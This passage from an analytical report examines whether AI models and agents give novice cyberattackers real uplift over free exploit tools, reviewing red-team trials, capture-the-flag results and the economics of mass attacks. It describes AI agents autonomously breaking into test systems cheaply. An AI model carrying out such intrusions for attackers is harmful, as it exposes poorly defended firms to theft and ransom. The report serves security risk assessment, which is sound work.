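Metasploit covers far less of the CVE catalogue. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted 2,628 exploits in Metasploit and 332,207 CVE entries, so Metasploit would cover less than 1% of the catalogue even if each exploit used a different flaw.

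Such low percentages make the obstacle look bigger than it is, because attackers ignore most flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published in 2025.

Public code is more common for the flaws that attackers use. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* (2026) counted 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation as of November 2026, and found a dated public exploit for 36.4% of them. The share is higher for flaws on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* used software that could analyse public Python code for 651 of the 1,186 listed flaws disclosed since 2019, so at least about 55% of those flaws had public code.

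Skilled attackers still use many flaws that beginners may not be able to exploit. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The ransomware gangs knew how to exploit these flaws, but someone who depended on published tools could not have done so. A missing exploit does not always stop a beginner, though, because some flaws are so simple that a written description is enough to exploit them.

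Published code also often fails. Dang and colleagues asked eight security experts to reproduce 150 flaws from public reports, and only 42, or 28%, could be reproduced directly. The reports typically lacked about 30% of the essential information, especially on how to set up the software and trigger the flaw. The success rate rose to 78.7% when the experts combined several sources and used a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors. AI can therefore help turn poor public code into working code, although a patient person could combine the sources without it.

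The experts had to install a vulnerable system before they could attack it, and trouble with this step was one of the main causes of failure. A real attacker does not face this problem because the victim has already installed the software. The 28% figure therefore probably understates how often public code would work for an expert against a real target. A beginner would presumably do worse with the same code.

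Neglected systems usually have more than one flaw, which helps the beginner. Suppose that 21.1% of flaws have public code and that 28% of this code works without repair. A beginner then has about a 5.9% chance of exploiting any one flaw. If a machine has k flaws and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one exploit works is:

1 − (1 − 0.059)^k

This gives about 46% for 10 flaws and 84% for 30. The real chances could be much lower, because many flaws can't be reached from the internet or don't give an intruder control of the machine. But beginners may well be able to break into a server that nobody has updated for years, even if they can't exploit most of its flaws.

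### Whether relying on free code was a real limit

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) gave a very different account of unskilled attackers in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They wrote in June that script kiddies previously could not exploit even known vulnerabilities without malicious code prepared by more skilled programmers. They argued that Claude Code can now write and run such code on demand, after it solved challenges that people using 2025 chatbots had almost never completed. They thought it reasonable to assume that novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

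RAND's claim about the past is compatible with step 5, which assumes that the attacker has ready-made tools. Someone making the objection can reply that depending on other people's code hardly matters when the code is free. Much of it is easy to find. Akhoundali and colleagues note that GitHub, the main website for sharing software, once removed some exploit code but, after security professionals complained, decided to allow code that can be used for both research and attacks.

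The reply that anyone could already exploit these systems is true of those with a reliable public exploit. More than ten years before RAND's report, a teenager used a free tool to find the vulnerability in TalkTalk's website. The reply fails for other systems, because an attacker who relies on free code has to wait for someone else to write and publish it.

How much this mattered depended on whether the attacker had a specific target. An attacker who would accept any victim could start with a working exploit and look for machines vulnerable to it, as AutoSploit did, and had little reason to care about flaws that had no exploit. But someone who wanted a particular company's data had to use whatever flaws that company had, and a missing exploit could end the attempt. An AI model that writes exploits on demand therefore probably helps unskilled people most when they have a specific target, though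 it also gives indiscriminate attackers more machines to choose from.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security in July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier described the broader change as a widening gap between skill and ability. He argued that breaking into systems took skill in 1998, when members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Script kiddies had the ability without the skill. He thinks AI is widening the gap much faster, although skilled attackers still get more out of AI.

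The objector can point out that, on this account, the gap opened long before AI. But Schneier also wrote that the number of potential attackers rose as hacking tools spread, and kept rising as the tools improved. If so, the tools never gave the ability to everyone, since each improvement brought in people who could not use the earlier ones or had not bothered to. Schneier gives no figures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

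He also argued that people who gain an ability without long training are less likely to absorb a profession's ethical rules. AI might then bring in attackers with less restraint than existing ones. Mirai's creators fit this argument poorly, since they were highly skilled and still turned to crime.

### Custom software and the steps after entry

Step 5 can hold for custom software with common errors, even though nobody publishes an exploit for a web page that only one company uses. TalkTalk's pages were specific to the company, but they contained a standard type of mistake that a beginner can look for in any website with sqlmap. The step is unlikely to hold when the flaw comes from the way a particular business works, such as a refund system that pays out twice under unusual conditions. To find that flaw, an attacker has to understand what the system is supposed to do.

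Attacks on industrial systems require even more knowledge of the target. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, said that attackers need to know the specific site deeply. Elite criminal hackers can obtain that knowledge, but a beginner with a general-purpose tool probably cannot. Uzun doubted that AI tools alone would have it either. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower suggests that a model can work out some of it during an attack, at least in a simulation.

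Being able to break into a system also doesn't mean being able to do damage. In 2018, Chris Morales of the security company Vectra Networks said that AutoSploit would only leave its user with a compromised machine, and that defenders would still have time to respond. An organisation with nobody monitoring its systems would probably not respond in that time, but the attacker would still have to know what to do next.

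Sometimes a beginner who can get into a system can also cause serious harm, because there is little left to do once inside. Mirai's creators could build the damage into the tool because a flood of traffic works much the same way whichever camera sends it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted files on the machines it reached without anyone directing it. At TalkTalk, the valuable data was in the database behind the vulnerable pages.

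Shutting down a whole company usually takes more work. The intruder has to find the important servers and backups, gain administrator rights and move between machines, and every network is different. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that, before advanced AI, attackers could reliably automate few of these steps. It cites a study of the Conti ransomware group, which advertised jobs that required substantial knowledge and training. A gang would have little reason to recruit such people if free tools could do the work.

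Criminals also sell access separately from the rest of the attack. Rapid7 found that the access most often sold on underground forums was "Domain User", which normally means the rights of an ordinary employee on a company network. Anyone with enough money can therefore get in without technical skill. But an ordinary account rarely gives control of the whole network, so the buyer still has to do the harder part of the attack or pay someone else to.

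Unskilled groups have sometimes avoided this part. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig described Lapsus$ and Killnet to Communications of the ACM as successful script kiddies with young or less knowledgeable members. The groups relied on denial-of-service attacks and deceiving people.

The objection that anyone can already exploit weakly defended systems applies more to getting in than to doing damage once inside. Free tools, leaked passwords and criminal markets already help beginners get in, but beginners without AI have had the least help with what comes next. AISI's range The Last Ones concentrated on that later part of an attack by starting the model inside the network.

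## Tests that compare AI with people and tools that lack it

Most tests of AI hacking include no people or older tools for comparison, so they measure only absolute capability. *ExploitGym* (2026), for example, gave models 898 tasks drawn from real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each task supplied an input that triggers the flaw, and the model had to turn it into a working exploit. The best models succeeded on what the paper calls a "non-trivial fraction" of the flaws. Hardly any beginner could write such exploits, but a beginner doesn't need to write one if a free one already exists. The models' success rate doesn't measure how often free exploits are available.

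Some studies compare AI's ability to attack with its ability to repair, rather than comparing AI with people or tools that lack it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well AI systems attack and repair the same flaws, including 209 publicly known errors in the way programs handle memory. The results are useful evidence on whether attack or repair is easier to automate, but they don't show how much either side gains over what it could already do.

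To measure marginal uplift, researchers need a control group that attacks the same targets without AI, and they should assign people to the groups at random. If both groups come from the same population and only one gets the AI, researchers can attribute later differences between them to the AI, as AISI explained when it described a trial of 500 people doing ordinary work tasks.

Meta used a weaker design in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Its 62 volunteers, half of them security experts, spent an hour on an attack exercise with a search engine, then a second hour with Meta's model Llama 3 405B as well. Any improvement in the second hour could have come from the model or from practice in the first.

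The uplift a trial measures also depends on what the control group may use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual definition of uplift, which is a change in human performance attributable to AI access. Marginal uplift is stricter because it compares AI with the best alternative. Suppose that 5% of beginners can break into a server unaided, 60% can with a free tool and 65% can with AI. A trial that compared AI users with unaided beginners would show an uplift of 60 percentage points, although the marginal uplift is only 5.

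### GPT-4 against two free tools

An early comparison of a model with existing tools shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up isolated copies of open-source software with 15 known flaws. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of each flaw, a terminal, a web browser and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. Nine other models and two free security tools, Metasploit and the website scanner ZAP, exploited none.

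The tools' score of zero means little. Fang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not run the tools on several of the flaws, for instance because the flaw was in a Python package, and that the tools cannot exploit flaws autonomously. Metasploit contains exploits, but a person normally chooses which one to use. The test therefore didn't measure what a beginner could do with Metasploit, a search engine and a few hours.

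The security researcher Chris Rohlf made a related criticism in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. GPT-4 could search the web, so it may have found and used them. Rohlf could not check this because Fang and colleagues did not release their prompts, code or the model's outputs. GPT-4 failed to exploit one flaw when Rohlf gave it only the official description and no web access, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied.

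Rohlf warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI", which is close to step 7 of the objection. But Rohlf also thought language models were very good at joining existing tools together and scaling up labour-intensive work. This implies a possible change in scale, although Rohlf did not think it altered the balance between attackers and defenders.

Fang and colleagues also compared the cost of using AI with that of hiring a human expert. An average run cost $3.52, and 40% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80. They estimated that an expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, but they didn't time one. At that wage, $8.80 pays for about 10 and a half minutes, and someone copying a few lines of public code might need less.

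Rohlf's broader conclusion, that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex flaws, no longer holds, as the results in *ExploitGym* alone show. His criticism of the comparison is still valid, but people continue to cite the figures without it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% and the 0% without mentioning that the tools could not be run on some of the flaws. It also calls the tools commercial, though both are open source.

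### Ready-made exploits with nobody to adjust them

A more direct test of step 5 is to run ready-made exploits against vulnerable machines and count the successes. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, did this on a cyber range with 204 vulnerable machines. They scanned the machines automatically, chose exploits from the results and ran each exploit in a fixed, carefully planned way. Only 8 of their 1,223 attempts succeeded, or about 0.7%, and all 8 used the same exploit. The tools therefore got into at most 8 machines, fewer than 4% of the total.

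Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not adjust them. This is strong evidence against the claim that a beginner can break into *any given* weakly defended system. The rate they found is also far below the 28% of flaws that Dang and colleagues' experts could reproduce directly from public reports. The two experiments used different flaws and methods, but much of the gap may come from the experts' ability to work out why an attempt failed and try again.

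The result is much weaker evidence against the claim that a beginner can find *some* soft target, since an attacker who would accept any victim needs only one working exploit. Holm and Sommestad also tested only attacks on server software, so their figure excludes factory passwords, leaked logins and faulty web pages like TalkTalk's. Their tools are about a decade old, and no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

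### RAND's trial of novices and technical users

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. They attempted three attack chains (series of linked challenges) covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the control groups had no AI.

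Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Sperisen and colleagues add that participants had eight hours and that some of the technical users had a background in cybersecurity. So not just anyone could break into these targets. However, they were purpose-built challenges, and ready-made tools are less likely to work on them than on a server with a well-known flaw. The failures are evidence against step 5 mainly for systems that take custom work to attack.

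On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates of uplift in chain completion were not statistically significant, so differences of that size could plausibly arise by chance. For example, if the trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and about half of each group finished, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points. An 18-point gain would then be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a 4-point loss to a 40-point gain.

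The meaning of an 18-point gain also depends on the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 20% would open the target to people who previously had almost no chance. A rise from 80% to 98% would make an easy break-in more reliable, and someone could fairly object that most beginners managed without AI. The second case is close to the limit, since an 18-point gain is impossible if the control group finishes more than 82% of the time.

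AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If the same happens outside the trial, AI could increase both the number of people who attempt attacks and their success rate. A trial that recruits and schedules its attackers cannot measure an increase in attempts, because everyone in the control group attempts the attack too.

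Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The comparisons are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who succeeded. If AI helps some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times raise the AI group's average and make AI look less helpful than it was.

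Half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point. Of those, 40% needed at least three follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the uplift from 2025 chatbots with their safeguards on. A model with fewer safeguards might have helped more.

### Novices with model-written code

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested smaller tasks that were meant to be within a novice's reach. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack scenarios, each divided into steps that experts had confirmed were feasible. Some attempts used code written by mid-2025 language models, and the others used only the internet. Novices with internet access are a better baseline than novices with no resources, since people without AI could look up existing instructions and tools.

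Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

Che and colleagues also estimated the effect for each of the eight tasks separately and then combined the estimates. This gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant. They suggest that eight tasks were too few for a precise estimate. Participants with the code tended to do better in both analyses, but there is real doubt about how far the benefit extends to other tasks.

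Weaker participants gained more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this could be regression to the mean, since someone who counts as weak because of one bad session will probably do better in the next, even without AI. Still, the pattern agrees with RAND's larger estimate for novices.

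An extra step also matters more at some points in an attack than at others. It might take a novice from a failed login to control of a server, or only move an incomplete attack slightly further along. Either way it adds the same amount to the average, so a count of completed break-ins would be a closer measure of harm.

### RAND's retest with an AI agent

Both trials tested 2025 models, mostly as assistants to a person. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of RAND's challenges using Claude Code with the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when processes stopped responding.

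On the harder chains, almost everyone failed to finish in eight hours, including people with chatbots, but a few months later an agent succeeded every time. That change is too large for chance to explain. The retest had no new control group, but this matters less than usual because people without AI are unlikely to have improved that much in the meantime. Some people could already finish the easiest chain, so its retest is stronger evidence that AI speeds up the attack than that it lets people complete an attack they otherwise couldn't.

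However, no novices took part in the retest. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. They accept that some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting, but expect chatbots to help. The inference is reasonable given how little guidance the researchers provided, but a novice might choose the wrong target, stop too early or fail to notice that a process had frozen.

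One model used progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. The measured times and costs may therefore be slightly too low for a fresh target. Real intruders could also benefit from earlier attacks if the owner of a compromised system had not fully cleaned it up.

The retest also had no defenders, the same limitation as AISI's undefended ranges. Sperisen and colleagues called for future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, and noted that tests of attack alone leave out whatever AI does for defenders. Neither omission affects the narrower question of whether AI can get into a neglected system that beginners can't, which it did on RAND's harder challenges.

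The retest used newer models, an agent instead of the chatbot, and researchers instead of the participants. A study of a live university hacking contest helps to separate the effects of these changes. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 contestants who could use an AI assistant for 24 hours, and in parallel ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges.

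The contestants' poor prompts and missing context often limited their results more than the models' reasoning did. Novices wrote worse prompts than experts, and some just kept asking until an answer worked. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. It cost $96.32 to run, and the advanced agents needed only about a fifth of the human teams' total working time. (Tang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of agent and model, so choosing the best one afterwards flatters the agents somewhat.)

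The contest didn't compare similar people with and without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. But it suggests why RAND's chatbots achieved so little in 2025. A novice using a chatbot has to describe the problem, carry out the advice and report what happened, and can go wrong at each stage. An agent does most of this itself, so trials with chatbots probably understate what a novice could do with an agent.

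### Who gained most at NeuroGrid

Accounts of a much larger competition conflict on who benefits from AI. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag event with 36 challenges. According to the company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams without AI attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the others.

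IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) described the results as a gain for experienced teams and a disappointment for weaker ones. That would contradict RAND and *Script Kiddie Uplift*. But it depends on which measure one uses:

| Teams compared | AI advantage in challenges solved | AI advantage in speed |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
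| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Strong teams gained most in speed, while weaker teams gained most in the number of challenges they could solve. The result for weaker teams agrees with the two trials. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, so it could not improve on that count. The best AI team solved 32.

The figure of 3.2 can also be inflated by challenges that few teams solved. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the other teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. A challenge that 4% of AI teams and 0.5% of other teams solved would contribute a ratio of 8. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

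Hack The Box's briefing reported that the AI teams were 43% faster on average, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that they were marginally slower. Speed figures that cover only successful teams have the same problem as RAND's, because AI may have turned some failures into slow successes.

Nobody assigned teams to use AI in NeuroGrid, although Hack The Box called the event a controlled comparison. Teams that already had better hackers, or the skill to build and direct agents, may have been more likely to enter with AI, in which case part of their advantage would have existed without it. The elite figures may also depend on very few teams, since 5% of 120 is six. NeuroGrid shows that teams using AI did better, but it is much weaker evidence that AI caused the difference. Hack The Box also sells training in these skills and advises readers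 to invest in it, so its larger claims call for caution.

### A trial that would isolate marginal uplift

None of these studies compares AI directly with the unskilled attacker whom the objection describes, a person equipped with good ready-made tools and attacking real soft targets. A trial could do so with three groups attacking identical copies of the same systems:

1. Ready-made tools run automatically, with no person adjusting them.
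2. Novices with the same tools and ordinary web search, but no AI.
3. Novices with the tools, web search and an AI agent.

Researchers would randomly assign novices to the second or third group. The difference between those two groups' results is the marginal uplift for novices. The difference between the results of the automated tools and those of the novices without AI shows how much a person's judgement contributes. Holm and Sommestad's result suggests it could contribute a lot. Everyone with AI should also have the ordinary tools, because a real attacker could use both.

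The choice of target systems could decide the result, because servers with well-known flaws would favour the tools while purpose-built puzzles would favour the AI. A fairer test would copy the mix of weaknesses found in deployed systems and give separate results for each kind of weakly defended system, from unlocked devices to networks that take custom work to attack.

The success rate should count every attempt, including those of people who give up. Time needs the same treatment, for example by counting how many participants have broken in after one hour, four hours and eight hours. This avoids comparing only the people who finished. Cost should include failures as well:

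cost per break-in = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successful break-ins

Suppose each group attacks 100 systems, and an hour of a person's time costs $20. The results might look like this:

| Group | Break-ins | Hours of human work | Tool and AI fees | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools alone | 10 | 1 | $10 | $3 |
| Novices with tools | 40 | 200 | $0 | $100 |
| Novices with tools and AI | 50 | 25 | $300 | $16 |

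In this invented case, AI raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points but cuts a novice's cost per break-in by 84%. Measuring only the success rate would miss the drop in cost, which matters most, and make the objection look nearly right. The tools alone appear cheapest because they get into only the 10 easiest systems. Comparing costs on the same kind of target would correct for this.

A trial like this would need more people than the existing ones. With one attempt per person, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference is approximately:

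n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Detecting a rise from 50% to 68%, the same size as the rise RAND estimated for novices, would take about 113 people in each group. RAND had about 78 in each half of its trial, including the technical participants. Detecting a rise from 90% to 95% on very soft targets would take about 430 people in each group. On such targets, researchers would probably learn more by measuring time and cost, because AI could affect those much more than the success rate.

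Researchers should also record how much human attention each attack needs. RAND's agent needed little beyond a simple prompt and an occasional restart. If a novice can leave ten such attacks running at once, a trial that gives each person one target at a time will not measure most of the gain.

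## Cost and scale: why many exploitable systems are left alone

Criminals could break into far more systems than they do. The objection from existing tools relies on the fact that beginners could already get into many weakly defended systems, but it doesn't explain why so many of those systems go unharmed each year. The Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley examined this puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), describing an "enormous gap between potential and actual harm" among internet users.

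Their explanation was that someone who attacks people in bulk needs the attack to make money on average across everyone they try, and many attacks that would work on a particular victim don't. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

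There are also too few attackers to target everyone. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculated that even if there were two million cybercriminals, the two billion people then online would outnumber them by a thousand to one. The published version, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, concludes that most assets escape exploitation because nobody targets them, however weak their defences. AI could put these assets at risk by making them worth an attacker's time.

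### When an attack pays

Herley's condition for a profitable attack is:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain per attempt, including failed attempts, and C is the average cost, which covers finding suitable victims, breaking in, and turning access into money. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. Since this doesn't happen, Herley concluded that cost is the main limit on attackers.

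In a scalable attack, such as mass phishing or a self-spreading worm, the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, so attacking twice as many people costs only slightly more. In a non-scalable attack, such as an intruder working through a company's network by hand, each target takes someone's time, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets.

In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said the best policy with a scalable attack is to "attack everyone as often as possible". But an attack on millions of people is easy to notice, so it attracts both defenders and rival criminals.

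*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that a non-scalable attacker needs victims who are much more valuable than average, and visibly so. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, for instance, because a few very rich people pull the average up. An attacker who needs victims of above-average wealth therefore ignores almost everyone.

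Valuable victims can also be hard to recognise. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the profitable firms as among the others:

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

This requirement is very demanding. By the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades to improve the test. An attacker without a good enough sign of which firms are profitable to attack has to leave most of the profitable ones alone too.

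If an attempt costs a thirtieth as much, only one attempt in 600 needs to pay off, and the sign needs to be only about 17 times as common among firms that are profitable to attack as among other firms. A language model that reads company websites and public records might also find better signs that would cost too much for a person to look for.

### A break-even example

Suppose that 100,000 small firms have neglected servers. An attempt on any of them succeeds 20% of the time, 2% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay hand over $5,000. The average gain from an attempt is:

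0.20 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $20

Whether anyone attacks depends on the cost:

| Case | Cost per attempt | Profit per attempt | Firms attacked | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | $150 | −$130 | 0 | 0 |
| AI does the work | $5 | $15 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| AI does the work, but each break-in needs $100 of cash-out work | $25 | −$5 | 0 | 0 |

Attacking all 100,000 of these firms brings in $2 million from the 400 victims who pay. At $150 an attempt, the attacks would cost $15 million, so nobody who wants to make money attempts them. At $5 an attempt, they cost $500,000 and are profitable, even though the success rate is still 20%.

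Cash-out work means turning access into money, for example by negotiating with victims and laundering payments. The attacker does this work only after a successful break-in, so $100 of it per break-in adds $20 to the average cost of an attempt, which is enough to stop the attacks again.

The second row shows why the objection doesn't justify dismissing the risk. Break-ins rise from zero to 20,000, even though people could already break into these firms and an AI attack is no more likely to succeed than a human one.

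In the third row, the AI again breaks in for $5, but no attacks follow. Inferring serious risk from cheap break-ins in a test therefore also requires showing that the rest of the operation is cheap enough. With these numbers, cash-out has to cost less than $75 per break-in, since ($20 − $5) ÷ 0.20 = $75.

A large saving can also matter less than a small one. Cutting the cost of an attempt from $150 to $30 still leaves the attack unprofitable, but cutting it from $25 to $15 makes all 100,000 firms worth attacking.

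In practice, the change would be more gradual because firms differ in what they can pay. With the same odds, an attacker who spends $150 per attempt profits only from firms that would pay more than $37,500. At $5 per attempt, the threshold falls to $1,250, or $6,250 with the cash-out work included. As costs fall, attackers can profitably target smaller and smaller firms.

The example also assumes that nobody could automate the attack before AI. Where a reliable public exploit exists, a script could already attempt the attack for very little money, as Mirai did against cameras and routers, so AI would save attackers much less. AI saves them the most on targets that used to need individual human attention. In RAND's retest, an agent solved a whole set of such challenges for less than $20 in model fees, so a fall from $150 to $5 is plausible for a single undefended server.

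### The cost of turning access into money

Evidence from the early 2010s suggests that getting the money out was often the hardest part of cybercrime. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive a stolen payment and forward it in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley therefore argued that the supply of mules limited theft from bank accounts, while stolen passwords sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. These prices suggest that criminals had more access than they could use.

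Compromised home computers were cheap as well, at $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries. A botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

This limit has since loosened without help from AI. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as another possible strategy, but Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe it as a popular choice with high expected profits and a well-developed supply of tools. They also note that Bitcoin has made illicit payments easier.

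An attack can do great damage and earn the attacker little. The WannaCry worm of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in about $250,000 in ransom, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. In the break-even example, if each break-in costs the victim $10,000, the attacker makes $1.5 million while the victims lose $200 million. Small criminal profits are therefore a poor guide to the harm that more attacks would do.

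WannaCry also shows the limits of the profit condition. Investigators attributed the worm to North Korea, and its purpose is still unclear. Governments may attack without expecting to make money, and so may teenagers who want to impress their friends, like the boy in the TalkTalk case. These attackers don't need to make money from a break-in, so making break-ins easier could lead directly to more attacks.

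### Is skilled labour the limit?

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argued that the cost of skilled labour and of developing exploits limits the number of attacks, rather than any shortage of vulnerable targets. They were concerned with "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. Such firms have got away with spending little on defence because attackers rarely targeted them.

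Murphy and Stone argued that labour was scarce because attacks needed human judgement at many stages, and the people capable of it could usually earn a comfortable living in lawful software jobs. They also argued that exploit development was demanding, citing 2017 research which found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average and that researchers' skills went out of date after about three years.

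They expected AI to relieve this shortage in two ways. An attacker could hand control to AI and supervise several attacks at once, and people without training in computer science could begin carrying out attacks. The agents of 2026 have confirmed much of the technical part of this prediction, at least in tests without defenders.

The evidence that labour was the main limit is weaker. Murphy and Stone inferred it largely from the large number of vulnerable firms and the small number of trained attackers. But attackers would also leave many vulnerable firms alone if they had too few ways to make money from small firms. Murphy and Stone cited Herley's work on how attackers choose targets, yet Herley gave as much weight to turning access into money as to breaking in. If making money from access is the main limit, AI that only breaks into systems would resemble the case in the third row of the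 table.

Murphy and Stone accepted that fear of arrest probably also deters attacks that would otherwise be profitable, but they argued that AI would weaken this deterrent. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as reusing the same malware or working at particular hours, whereas an AI system can write new code each time and work around the clock. This is plausible, but ransom payments and rented servers still leave traces, and someone who attacks 100,000 firms leaves many more than someone who attacks ten.

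Attackers may also hold back for fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone replied that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't reliably predict the damage they will do. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol in the southern United States, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause widespread disruption. Fear of provoking a government is also a poor explanation for why small firms go unharmed, since an attack on one small firm is unlikely to do so.

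Defenders would eventually respond to a wave of attacks, limiting how long the added harm would last. Murphy and Stone doubted that trailing-edge firms could respond quickly. Many firms would be trying to hire from the same small pool of security staff at once, and repairing neglected systems takes time. The credit agency Equifax had spent two years on a security improvement plan before its 2017 breach and still had not met several of the plan's main goals.

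### The fixed cost of a new exploit

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that mass attackers avoid developing a new exploit while an old one still earns enough. A new exploit has a large upfront cost, whereas an existing one costs very little to run. Earnings from the old exploit decline only gradually as system owners install fixes, so waiting is often the most profitable choice.

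Their model gives the best time to introduce a new exploit as:

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

C is the cost of developing the exploit and r is the revenue from one compromised machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover the cost. M is the number of additional machines the new exploit can reach, λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer when the exploit costs more, and less time when it reaches more additional machines.

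Suppose a new exploit reaches no additional machines, so M is zero. If developing it costs as much as the revenue from 1,000 machines, the wait is ln(1,000)/δ. If AI cuts the cost to the revenue from 10 machines, the wait is ln(10)/δ, a third as long. If the cost falls to the revenue from one machine, there is no wait.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million computers. Mass attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

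The main exception supports the theory. Attackers exploited two flaws in the same version of the Internet Explorer browser, but the second exploit took almost no work to develop because its code was little more than a rearranged copy of the first. If AI makes most exploits that easy to develop, attackers will have much less reason to leave the other flaws in a program alone. In Allodi and colleagues' equation, as the cost of developing an exploit approaches zero, the attacker comes to resemble the all-powerful opponent of traditional security theory, who can exploit any flaw at any time.

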